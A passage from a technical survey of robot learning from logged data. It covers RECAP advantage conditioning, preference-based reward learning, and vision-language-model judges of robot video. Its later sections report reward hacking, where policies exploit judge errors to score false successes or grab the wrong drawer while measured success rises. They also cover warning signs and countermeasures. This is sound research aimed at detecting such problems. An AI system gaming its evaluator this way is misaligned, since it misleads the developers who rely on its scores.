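Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, applied advantage conditioning to a large VLA. They work at Physical Intelligence, the robotics company that also developed π0.5. Their method, RECAP, begins with pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. To improve the policy on one task, the team then does the following:

1. Train the policy further on demonstrations of the task, with every action labelled positive.
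2. Run the robot. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert may take over during some of them.
3. Train a value network on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. Use it to label the actions, train the policy on everything, and return to step 2.

In each round, both networks start again from their pretrained versions, because this kept them from drifting over several rounds.

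The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which gets 0 if the attempt succeeds and a large penalty if it fails. In a successful attempt, the total reward from any moment onwards is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value network divides the range of possible totals into 201 bins, predicts a probability for each bin, and uses these probabilities to calculate the average total. For example, if it assigned equal probability to −100 and −300 and none to other totals, the value would be −200.

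The network bases its estimates on the totals that attempts achieved rather than on guesses about the next action. This avoids the main cause of overrated actions described above.

To judge an action, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead:

advantage = rewards over 50 steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value is −200 before and −120 after. The 50 steps cost 50 points, so the advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30. The robot used 50 steps to make the progress that normally takes 80. If it had crumpled the shirt it was folding and the value had dropped to −260, the advantage would have been −50 − 260 + 200 = −110. (In practice, the team scales values to between −1 and 0, because tasks differ in length.)

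An action with an advantage of +30 counts as positive only if the threshold is below +30. In their 2025 preprint on *π∗0.6*, Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was already reliable but slow, they lowered this share to about 10%.

The VLA receives the label as ordinary text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before it produces its actions. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns to act without one. The developer can then exaggerate the difference between labelled and unlabelled behaviour, but exaggerating it too much makes the robot move too aggressively. The policy runs without the value network, so RECAP doesn't slow the robot down.

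RECAP makes an exception to this labelling for takeovers, marking everything the expert does as positive whatever the value network predicts. Even a rescue that pulls the cup back across the keyboard counts as good. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that experts don't always act optimally and that taking over disrupts the attempt. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself, and rely on the robot's own attempts for finer improvements such as speed.

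### What RECAP achieved

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. They measured the success rate and *throughput*, the number of successful attempts per hour. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, throughput more than doubled compared with the policy trained only on demonstrations, and the failure rate fell by about half. The success rate was at least 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours in a row and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

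With T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, all without takeovers, raised throughput by 50%. In box assembly, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

For T-shirts and shorts, the team also trained policies on the same data with AWR and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Neither method improved much on the starting policy, and both had far lower throughput than RECAP. AWR succeeded reasonably often but was slow, and PPO was stable only with a very tight limit on each update. Some of the gap may come from how the team tuned each method, since RECAP's threshold for this task favoured speed.

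An outside comparison, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit when it tested RECAP without human corrections on five tasks. RECAP raised the average success rate of π0.5 from 62.7% to 68.0%. With another policy, RECAP reached 61.3% and AWR 60.0%. All these percentages are multiples of 1/75, which suggests 75 attempts per method. If so, RECAP produced four more successes than π0.5 alone and one more than AWR.

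Chen and colleagues compared RECAP with their own method, which predicts the results of possible corrections and trains on the best ones. Their method raised π0.5 to 88.0%. For a fair comparison, they left out takeovers, which their method doesn't use, but takeovers are a large part of RECAP on difficult tasks. Their result mainly suggests that labelling a robot's own attempts helps less when the robot rarely finds a good solution.

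Yang and colleagues criticise RECAP's value network because its values describe the average behaviour in the log, which includes old policies and human operators. If the robot has since learned to recover from a bad grasp, that grasp may still get a very low value. In a phone-assembly task, they found that values of this kind could give a high advantage to closing the gripper on nothing. Their method, ALOE, instead estimates the value of the current policy's own actions and uses pessimism to limit overestimates. It had the highest success rate on all four of their tasks, with 60 attempts per task, though they compared it with RECAP itself only on phone assembly.

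Amin and colleagues list other limits of RECAP. People still have to judge attempts, take over and reset the scene. The robot explores only through random variation in its actions and through what experts show it. The team chose the number of bins, the threshold and the labels for takeovers because they worked, without testing the alternatives systematically. RECAP also collects a batch of data before each update, so the robot doesn't learn during an attempt.

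### A reward for success and speed

RECAP's reward favours speed but doesn't otherwise specify how the robot should do a task. Suppose the coffee arm takes ten steps a second and uses each route on half its trips. The direct route then scores −40 and the detour −60, so the average is −50. Over the whole trip, the direct route has an advantage of +10 and the detour −10. RECAP would therefore teach the arm to carry coffee over the laptop, even if every owner objected.

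Developers can prevent this by how they define success. In the espresso task, spilling coffee counted as failure. Raters judged several aspects of each attempt's quality, and the team combined these judgments into one success label. If the laptop's owner marked every crossing as a failure, with a penalty of 200, the direct route would score −240 and the average would be −150, giving the detour an advantage of +90.

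Amin and colleagues tested a stricter definition of success, in which the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar centred and facing up. The robot started from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this result to the robot's own attempts alone, but the appendix to their preprint also lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the robot learned without help.

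A strict definition works well for a firm requirement like the collar, but not for a trade-off. An owner who would wait three seconds to avoid a crossing, but not thirty, can't express that by marking attempts as successes or failures. If crossings count as failures, the large penalty makes any detour within the time limit worthwhile. A single label also doesn't show which quality was at fault, an objection Torne and colleagues raise.

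A preference can also be included through the choice of data. If every demonstration goes around the laptop, the direct route may never appear in the log, leaving the policy no example of it to copy. An expert can also take over whenever the arm heads for the laptop, because RECAP labels the expert's detour positive even though it takes longer. But if the robot's own attempts include some fast crossings, the value network will still favour them.

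### Labelling a log with comparisons

The remaining option is to change the reward, either with a general model that judges robot videos or with comparisons from the people the robot serves. Shin and colleagues showed that the comparisons can come entirely from the log:

1. Cut the logged trajectories into short segments.
2. Train several reward networks on the comparisons collected so far.
3. Show a person the pair of segments on which the networks disagree most, and repeat.
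4. Use the learned reward to score every step in the log.
5. Run offline reinforcement learning on the scored log.

If a share p of the networks prefers one segment over the other, the disagreement is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when they split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The robot doesn't have to move to produce the questions, so there is no risk of a spill.

In a small maze, a reward learned from ten comparisons, five random and five chosen this way, gave 93.5% of the performance achieved with the true reward, compared with 78.2% using only random pairs. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. In a larger maze, the preferred route avoided a region in the middle, like the space above the laptop. After 25 comparisons chosen this way, the policy took the longer route around that region.

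Shin and colleagues also ran a pilot in which six people each answered 100 comparisons. The best version of the method scored 122.6 on reaching a goal in the maze, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. All six people also taught the simulated robot to circle an open area in the requested direction. Pooling everyone's answers worked better than using most individuals' answers alone, but pooling was possible only because they were all teaching the same goal.

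Venkataraman and colleagues used a vision-language model instead of a person to judge which of two images from the log was closer to a written goal. Their log contained 485 attempts by a robot to pull a sleeve onto people's arms, including failures. They learned a reward from 4,000 labelled pairs, then used it to train a policy with IQL.

The tests used three garments, with five attempts per garment on each of two artificial arms. On a manikin's arm, the policy covered about 90% of the arm on average, the same as a cloned policy. On a robot arm with an unfamiliar shape, which stood in for a human arm, it covered 83%, while the cloned policy covered 32%. The cloned policy kept moving forward instead of following the forearm, so the sleeve got stuck.

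The vision-language model sometimes failed to detect that the robot was still holding the garment and wrongly reported that the person was already dressed. Once it reported a hanger that wasn't there. The method compares single images, so it can't detect whether the robot pulled too fast. Learning a person's wishes about speed would require video clips or some other source of data.

In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) extend comparisons of only ten pairs of clips to the unlabelled clips in the log. A pretrained video network turns every clip into a list of numbers. Optimal transport then matches whole unlabelled clips to labelled ones, whereas Tian and colleagues used it to match frames within videos.

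Suppose somebody has preferred a clip of the detour to a clip of the direct route. A new clip X matches the detour with a weight of 0.8 and the direct route with 0.2, while for another clip, Y, the weights are reversed. The method compares the evidence for the two possible orders:

score = 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6

A score of 1 would mean X is certainly better, and −1 would mean Y is. Luu and colleagues kept only pairs with scores far enough from zero, and trained the reward model on these pairs and the original ten. They drew the additional pairs from pools of 10,000 for simulated walking and running and 50,000 for simulated arm tasks.

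The method reportedly outperforms earlier offline methods when labels are scarce, and learns useful rewards on real tabletop tasks. But it can only spread a preference that the video network can represent. If one route passes a few centimetres closer to a laptop than another, a network trained on videos of human activities may represent their clips almost identically, and the new labels would then be close to random.

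### When a wrong reward works just as well

A good score after offline training doesn't necessarily show that the robot learned the right reward. Venkataraman and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a simulated drawer-opening task. When three-quarters of the labels were wrong, the arm still opened the drawer 92% of the time if it had trained on a log of expert attempts, but never if it had trained on a log of random movements.

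Shin and colleagues had already found this problem in D4RL, a widely used collection of logs for testing offline reinforcement learning. They trained policies with AWR on the true reward, on a constant equal to the average true reward, and on zero everywhere. The table shows some of the scores, which are comparable only within a row because the units differ between tasks.

| Simulated task and log | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
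|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopping, medium-quality log | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Two-legged running, medium-quality log | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Two-legged running, expert log | 468 | 511 | 493 |
| Small maze, trips to random places | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Larger maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 |

With a zero reward, every action has an advantage of zero, so AWR gives them all the same weight and becomes ordinary cloning. Cloning is enough when the log contains mostly good behaviour. In the mazes, the log contains trips to many places, so the policy needs a reward that specifies the destination.

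Policies trained on logged data with the wrong reward can still perform well, and cloning doesn't fully explain why. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms, using zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. In some tasks, policies trained on these wrong rewards did much better than cloned policies, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

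Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism combined with the way people collect data. In the hopping task, the recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to anything that leads outside the recorded data, so it avoids movements that end in a fall, whatever the reward. The policy keeps the robot upright and hopping, which happens to be most of what the true reward encourages. They call this tendency to stay within the data a *survival instinct*.

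The same thing could happen with the coffee arm. If operators always stopped the recording when the cup got close to the laptop, a pessimistic policy might learn to keep the cup away from the laptop even when trained on a meaningless reward. This can be useful. When Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the logs of a safety benchmark, ordinary offline methods performed about as well as the best specialised ones on most tasks.

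But the data can also push the policy the wrong way. If the log contains only direct routes, even a perfect reward can't make a method that stays close to the log take the detour. More varied data make the detour possible, but they also let the policy do more things while staying close to the log, so it depends more on the reward being right. Li and colleagues found that policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse when the logs came from several different policies. Policies trained with wrong rewards also did no better than cloning in most of the running tasks, where every recording had the same length.

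Li and colleagues therefore recommend training with wrong rewards as a control. They measure how much the data help by themselves with

data bias = best possible score / (best possible score − worst score with a wrong reward)

If the best possible score is 100 and the worst wrong reward still gives a score of 80, the result is 5. If the worst wrong reward gives a score of 20, the result is 1.25, and a good score is much better evidence that the robot learned from the reward.

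Venkataraman and colleagues included such a control in their simulations. When trained on the random log, the policy opened the drawer in 91% of attempts with the learned reward and 19% with a constant reward, so the learned reward clearly mattered. With the medium-quality log, the figures were 85% and 84%. Their dressing experiment had no constant-reward version, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the vision-language model's labels. Luu and colleagues ran their simulated tests on D4RL and Meta-World, the two collections in which Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards often work, so those tests need the same control.

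A more direct check for preference learning is to train on opposite preferences with the same log. Shin and colleagues did this with a pole attached to a moving cart, using 1,000 random trajectories of 200 steps each. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 200, in which the cart stayed in view while the pole behaved as requested.

| Requested behaviour | In the log | After training |
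|---|---|---|
| Balance upright | 23 | 111 |
| Spin clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The log contained about equal amounts of spinning in each direction, so it can't be the reason the policy learned whichever direction the comparisons favoured. A developer could test the coffee arm similarly by training one policy with w_l = 3 and another with w_l = 1. If both took the detour at a desk where it adds two seconds, the log would be determining the route regardless of the owner's preference.

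## Using learned judges of robot video as the reward

Comparisons, success labels and takeovers take people's time, and developers need new ones for every task. A vision-language model could do some of this judging instead. It receives a video of the coffee arm and the instruction "move the cup to the far end of the desk", and returns a score that serves as the reward. RECAP's value network also scores what the cameras record, but it needs labelled attempts at the same task. A general judge would have to work on tasks, rooms and robots that it hasn't trained on.

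### Success, progress or a comparison

A developer can ask the model for different kinds of judgement:

- Success: whether the robot completed the task, as 0 or 1.
- Progress: how far the robot has got, either after every frame or once at the end.
- A comparison: which of two videos fits the instruction better.

Success is easy to define, but if the judge rewards only success, a robot that never succeeds gets the same reward for every attempt. A progress score can distinguish an arm that dropped the cup halfway from one that never picked it up. A judge can also compare two attempts without scoring them on a scale.

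In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one model to predict success from video and others to predict progress, then used the predictions as rewards on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success did much worse. A progress scale from 1 to 5 worked about as well as a continuous one, and they chose it for their main dataset because people can apply it more consistently.

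### Making failures out of successes

A judge also has to learn what failure looks like, but public robot datasets contain mostly successes. Lee and colleagues turned successes into failures without recording any new videos, in two ways:

- They changed the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the video shows partial progress on putting the pepper on a shelf, and no progress on cleaning the pot.
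- They cut the clip short, so that it ended before the robot had finished.

Language models wrote the new instructions and scores, and a further check removed examples that didn't fit the scoring rules. The team added attempts from RoboArena, a collection of robot tests in which people scored each attempt. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples.

People checked the labels of another 2,831 episodes to test these and 20 other models. The table gives the average error of some models on the 1-to-5 scale, for all episodes and for RoboArena alone.

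| Model | All episodes | RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The artificial failures helped mainly on other artificial failures. When the team left them out of training, the 4B model's average error over all episodes rose from 0.85 to 1.45, but its error on RoboArena stayed at about 0.80. Lee and colleagues note that RoboArena uses only one type of robot, and conclude that a judge needs failures from many robots and scenes. But RoboArena is also the part of the test with natural failures, so it is unclear how well relabelled successes prepare a judge for real mistakes.

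More accurate judges trained better policies. In the simulated tasks, the correlation between a judge's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.83. The judges compared were versions of one network, from before training to the end of it, so the correlation is good evidence that a much better judge helps, but weaker evidence about small differences between good judges.

The team also trained a physical arm on two tasks. The rewards came either from a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure, or from one of two models. The table shows success rates over 20 attempts.

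| Reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came close to the person on the drawer task, where the gap was only two attempts, but not on the other.

### Learning from comparisons that nobody made

Progress is hard to label when an attempt fails. If the arm carries the cup halfway and drops it, is the task half done or further away than at the start? It is much easier to say that the attempt was worse than a success. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, use this to learn from failures without progress labels. Their dataset has over one million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people, and training minimizes

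loss = progress loss + comparison loss + success loss

For a successful demonstration of T frames, the progress target at frame t is t/T, so it is 0.5 halfway through. The comparison loss is the usual log loss, except that the network receives both videos together. The success loss trains the network to recognise the frame in which the robot finishes.

A program builds the comparisons from existing recordings:

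- A success beats a failure at the same task.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task, which also gets a progress target of zero throughout.
- A stretch of a demonstration beats the same stretch followed by its own reversal, as if the arm had carried the cup forward and then brought it back.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 trajectories from three institutions, none of which any of the models had trained on. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task with Kendall's rank correlation:

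correlation = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B, the best earlier model. If there were no ties, these scores would mean that Robometer ordered 82% of pairs correctly and RoboReward 4B ordered 75%. When trained on RoboReward's data, Robometer reached 0.55, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for most of the improvement.

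The correlation was 0.31 with progress labels alone, 0.54 after adding comparisons, and 0.64 after also adding failed attempts. A common test of robot judges would not have shown this improvement. It measures how closely scores rise with time in videos of successful attempts, and all three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on it.

A physical robot arm learning to put a bowl on a table improved its success rate from 20% to 85% after about 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's reward. With RoboReward 4B, it reached 55%. On a longer task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward produced no improvement. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the arm moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer also helped policies learn from logged data. When they were trained with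 IQL on a mixture of good and poor demonstrations, their success rates on two tasks averaged 2.4 times those of the best alternative.

People still had to reset the scene between attempts. Robometer can't measure force, so it may not detect that a gripper is squeezing a paper cup too hard until the cup visibly buckles. Liang and colleagues also didn't train it to recognise dangerous situations.

### Progress or just elapsed time?

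A target of t/T treats every passing second as progress. *Yuheng* (2026) argues that this makes judges give scores that are too high when an attempt stalls or goes backwards. One way to check is to play a successful video forwards and then backwards. The score should rise and then fall, but a judge that has learned to track elapsed time will keep raising it.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) included this test in a benchmark of 35 tasks, which also covered altered instructions and attempts to recover from mistakes. Among models that received no example of the task, Flora, a judge built for robots, had the best overall score, 53.0. The general-purpose models GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 48.3, 41.9 and 38.0, ahead of Robometer with 32.8. RoboReward 8B scored only 1.8, but its developers had trained it to grade the outcome of an attempt, while many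 of the tests follow scores throughout the attempt.

Even the leading models were bad at recognising failure and recovery. Flora scored 15.6 on this, compared with 81.4 for tracking progress. A judge with this weakness could reward an arm for reaching towards a dropped cup even if it never picked the cup up.

Larger models don't seem to solve the problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) tested whether judges could tell rising from falling progress in 17,381 short steps. Progress fell in only 1,702 of the steps, so a judge that always answered "rising" would have been right 90% of the time. On a measure that gives rises and falls equal weight, the larger version in each model family scored between 0.007 lower and 0.027 higher than the smaller one.

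### Whose preferences do the labels express?

None of the automatic labels above records how anyone wanted the robot to do the task. RoboReward's scores describe how fully the robot met the instruction, and Robometer's comparisons come from outcomes, tasks and the order of frames. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on what they call preferences, but a program assigned these too. It ranked expert runs above runs that stopped halfway, and ranked both above random movements.

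Like plain success labels, these judges can't distinguish between the two coffee routes. RoboReward's rules would give both a 5, and nothing in Robometer's training would lead it to score one higher than the other.

Labels written by another model carry that model's inconsistencies. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had one model score items and also compare them in pairs. In 20% of the pairs, the item with the higher score lost the comparison. The comparisons were closer to human rankings than the scores were, so the team adjusted the scores to fit them. This made the labels consistent, but they still relied on comparisons made by a model.

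Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models' scores with the scores people had given robot attempts for RoboArena. The models ranked 72 to 77% of pairs of attempts the same way people did on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52 to 62% on tool-use tasks, little better than guessing. They also gave high scores to attempts that people would have penalised. In one, the robot had to lift a lid and put it down "without colliding with the bowl". The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising.

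This suggests that adding "don't go over the laptop" to the instruction may not be enough, because the judge also has to detect the crossing and lower its score. Even a judge that matched RoboArena's evaluators perfectly would reflect their preferences, which may differ from the laptop owner's.

### When the policy exploits the judge

A policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of a judge that is usually right, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) describe another example of this reward hacking in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. A simulated arm had to pick up a nut and fit it onto a peg, and a vision-language model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The model often reported success as soon as the arm had picked up the nut. During training, the policy triggered more and more of these false positives but never completed the task.

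A coffee arm could similarly learn to hold the cup above the far end of the desk and never put it down. Missed successes slow learning, but false positives like these usually do more harm because they give the policy an easier goal to pursue instead.

A developer who measured real success would notice the problem with the nut immediately. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CRITICHACK*, 2026) found a kind of reward hacking that this check misses, because the policy also gets better at the task. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They counted an attempt as a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer didn't open far enough and the robot pulled the upper one further open instead.

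Training started from a diffusion policy that opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-object mistake in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, with a reward from Robometer, RoboReward 8B or the simulator's own measure of task completion. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over several runs.

| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
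| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With either learned reward, a developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training was working. Training with the simulator's measure raised success without a clear increase in wrong-object failures, so the learned rewards caused the increase in those failures. Robometer's published training recipe, which also ends an attempt once the model classifies it as successful, had the same effect. In a related experiment with the drawers, Robometer's success test classified 89% of wrong-object failures as successful, but only 73% of real successes.

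The policies behaved the same way on a physical arm. Across 120 attempts per reward, the starting policy pulled the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. That rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores in simulation and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer's scores and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

Liang and colleagues had found that Robometer helped their arm avoid the wrong object, and had criticised RoboReward for rewarding that mistake. Their result may differ from Luo and colleagues' because their alternatives were less similar. Much of Robometer's training contrasts one task with another, but the two drawers require the same action in slightly different places. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer but still gave higher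 scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### How a good average hides the problem

Robometer's overall accuracy did not reveal this. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

Of the 424 failures, 352 were not wrong-object failures, and most of these made little progress. Robometer scored successes above them with probability 0.914. Against the 72 wrong-object failures, the probability was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

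(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

The easy failures made up 83% of the total, so they hid the fact that Robometer could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

AWR's weighting formula, applied to whole attempts, explains why both outcomes then became more common. The formula multiplies each attempt's original probability by exp(score / temperature), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the drawer task, the average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 over all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. For illustration, the table gives every attempt its group's average score and uses a temperature of 0.5.

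| Outcome | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.64 | 17% | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14% | 23% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 69% | 47% |

With gentle training, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than that of the attempts it competes with. Wrong-object failures therefore increase along with successes, even though successes score higher, because both score much higher than the attempts they replace.

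With a very low temperature, only the highest scores matter. In another set of drawer experiments, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Training that concentrated on the top scores made the robot choose the wrong drawer more often and reduced its real success rate. This is the more familiar form of overoptimization, which researchers have also studied in language models.

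Luo and colleagues used the formula to make predictions about a second task, in which a robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack took the place of a right one. They therefore compared the scores of right and wrong stacks. Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from one of the two positions, whether it was the red cube or the decoy.

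They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks when a nearly red decoy stood in the favoured position, but not when the cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase if the policy trained with both the nearly red decoy and a clearly blue one. All three predictions were right. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first case and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

These results limit what a developer can conclude from Lee and colleagues' correlation of 0.83 between a judge's average accuracy and the robot's success. A judge can be accurate on average and raise success while also teaching the robot a particular mistake.

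### Warning signs

Each of these problems leaves signs that a developer can look for.

| Warning sign | How to look for it |
|---|---|
| The learned reward rises but real success doesn't | Have a person or a simulator judge some attempts independently |
| One kind of failure rises along with success | Count each kind of failure separately |
| The score ignores a detail of the instruction | Name another object and score the same video again |
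| The score follows the clock | Play the video backwards |
| A failure scores higher than the attempts it competes with | Score the starting policy's attempts before training |

The last check is the most useful, because it can prevent a bad training run. The developer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and compares the average scores. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label by watching the videos. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven in which they made the prediction before training.

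The check covers only outcomes that someone has thought to label. A developer of the coffee arm could label every attempt in which the cup passes over the laptop. Many of these attempts would deliver the cup and so get high scores, while attempts that failed early would get low ones. The check would then predict that training will make the arm pass the cup over the laptop more often, even if the judge never scores a failure as a success.

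### Countermeasures

In the drawer task, training more gently slowed the growth of wrong-object failures but didn't stop it, so the developer has to change the reward.

One option is to give the judge better instructions. Gumbsch and colleagues do this automatically, with 3 to 10 demonstrations. They cut each demonstration off at every frame, which produces many clips of unfinished attempts and some of finished ones. A second model then repeatedly rewrites the instruction, and the method keeps any version that improves

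score = share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted

In a task where the arm had to move a can, the judge accepted every finished clip under the original instruction but also 26.1% of unfinished ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. Under the best new instruction, it accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject everything would score 1, nearly as high, so the team runs the search ten times to avoid ending up with one.

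The new instructions improved policies in several simulated tasks. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, the policy did about as well as one trained with a hand-written test for success. But the clips all come from good demonstrations, so the judge learns to recognise unfinished work but not mistakes such as spilling something or opening the wrong drawer. The method could also fit the instruction too closely to the camera view and lighting in those few recordings.

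Examples of real failures address this more directly. Tian and colleagues found that describing typical failures to a vision-language model barely helped, but adding videos of real failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model also needed examples of how the reward should change during a failure, and agreement then improved by about 10%. The team used human preferences to choose these examples, so the method still depends on people's judgement. They urge developers to keep and publish recordings of failures, which most robot datasets leave out.

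Luo and colleagues tried several repairs for the drawer task. A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator raised the success rate without increasing wrong-object failures. Two simpler repairs failed. Subtracting the score for "open the upper drawer" from the score for the requested drawer ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Giving no reward whenever another drawer moved also penalized successful attempts, because the robot often nudged other drawers on the way.

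Their most successful repair needs a simulator but no labels. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, and Robometer scores new images of the result, so the robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. Success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared.

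This repair could make the reward worse at capturing preferences about how the robot does a task. If the coffee arm pushed the laptop off the desk on its way to the far end, the simulator would put the laptop back before the judge received the images. The reward would then not reflect the damage unless the instruction had mentioned the laptop.

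## Which methods from language-model preference training work on robots

Language-model developers also have several ways to limit how much a policy exploits a learned reward model. They can train directly on comparisons without a reward model, penalize the policy for moving too far from its starting point, or sample several answers and keep the best. Robotics researchers have tried all three methods, but have usually had to adapt them first.

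### How DPO works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the usual goal of preference training, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own actions. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they move apart. β sets how much this distance counts, and has nothing to do with the β in the noisy choice model. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPRO*, outline how this goal leads to DPO's loss:

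1. The best policy for a reward r is π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = β × log(π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) + β × log Z(s).
3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If both actions come from the same state, the Z terms cancel.

This leaves a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

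loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen − β × log-ratio of rejected)

Here "log-ratio" means log(π/π_ref), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Suppose the new policy is 7.4 times as likely as the reference to produce the chosen answer (a log-ratio of +2) and 0.37 times as likely to produce the rejected one (a log-ratio of −1). With β = 0.1, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is σ(0.2 + 0.1) = σ(0.3) = 0.57. The loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

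The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −9 and −12 also give 0.57, although the policy would then produce the chosen answer about 8,100 times less often than the reference does, and the loss doesn't determine which answers it produces instead.

### What DPO assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares two answers and assumes they respond to the same prompt. A developer can easily give a language model the same prompt twice, but a robot arm that has knocked over a cup can't try again from the same state unless somebody puts everything back. If the two actions come from different states, their normalizing terms Z, which depend on the state, differ and don't cancel in the DPO loss.

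A language model's next state is just the text so far plus the word fragment it chose, but a robot's next state depends partly on chance. A person who judges by the result may therefore prefer a careless attempt that was lucky to a careful one that was unlucky, and DPO will then make the careless movement more likely.

Finally, DPO needs the probability of each action. Language models output it directly, but flow-matching policies don't. Computing it for them means tracing the steps from noise to action backwards and calculating how much those steps stretch or squeeze the surrounding space, which is too slow to repeat throughout training.

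Some VLAs avoid this difficulty by outputting actions as tokens. OpenVLA, an open-source model, divides the range of each number in an action into 256 bins and predicts a bin as if it were a word. The probabilities are then easy to compute, but the usual loss treats every wrong bin alike, which *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls a mismatch. A movement one bin away from the right one is nearly perfect, while one 200 bins away could hit a wall.

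### Comparing clips with different starting points

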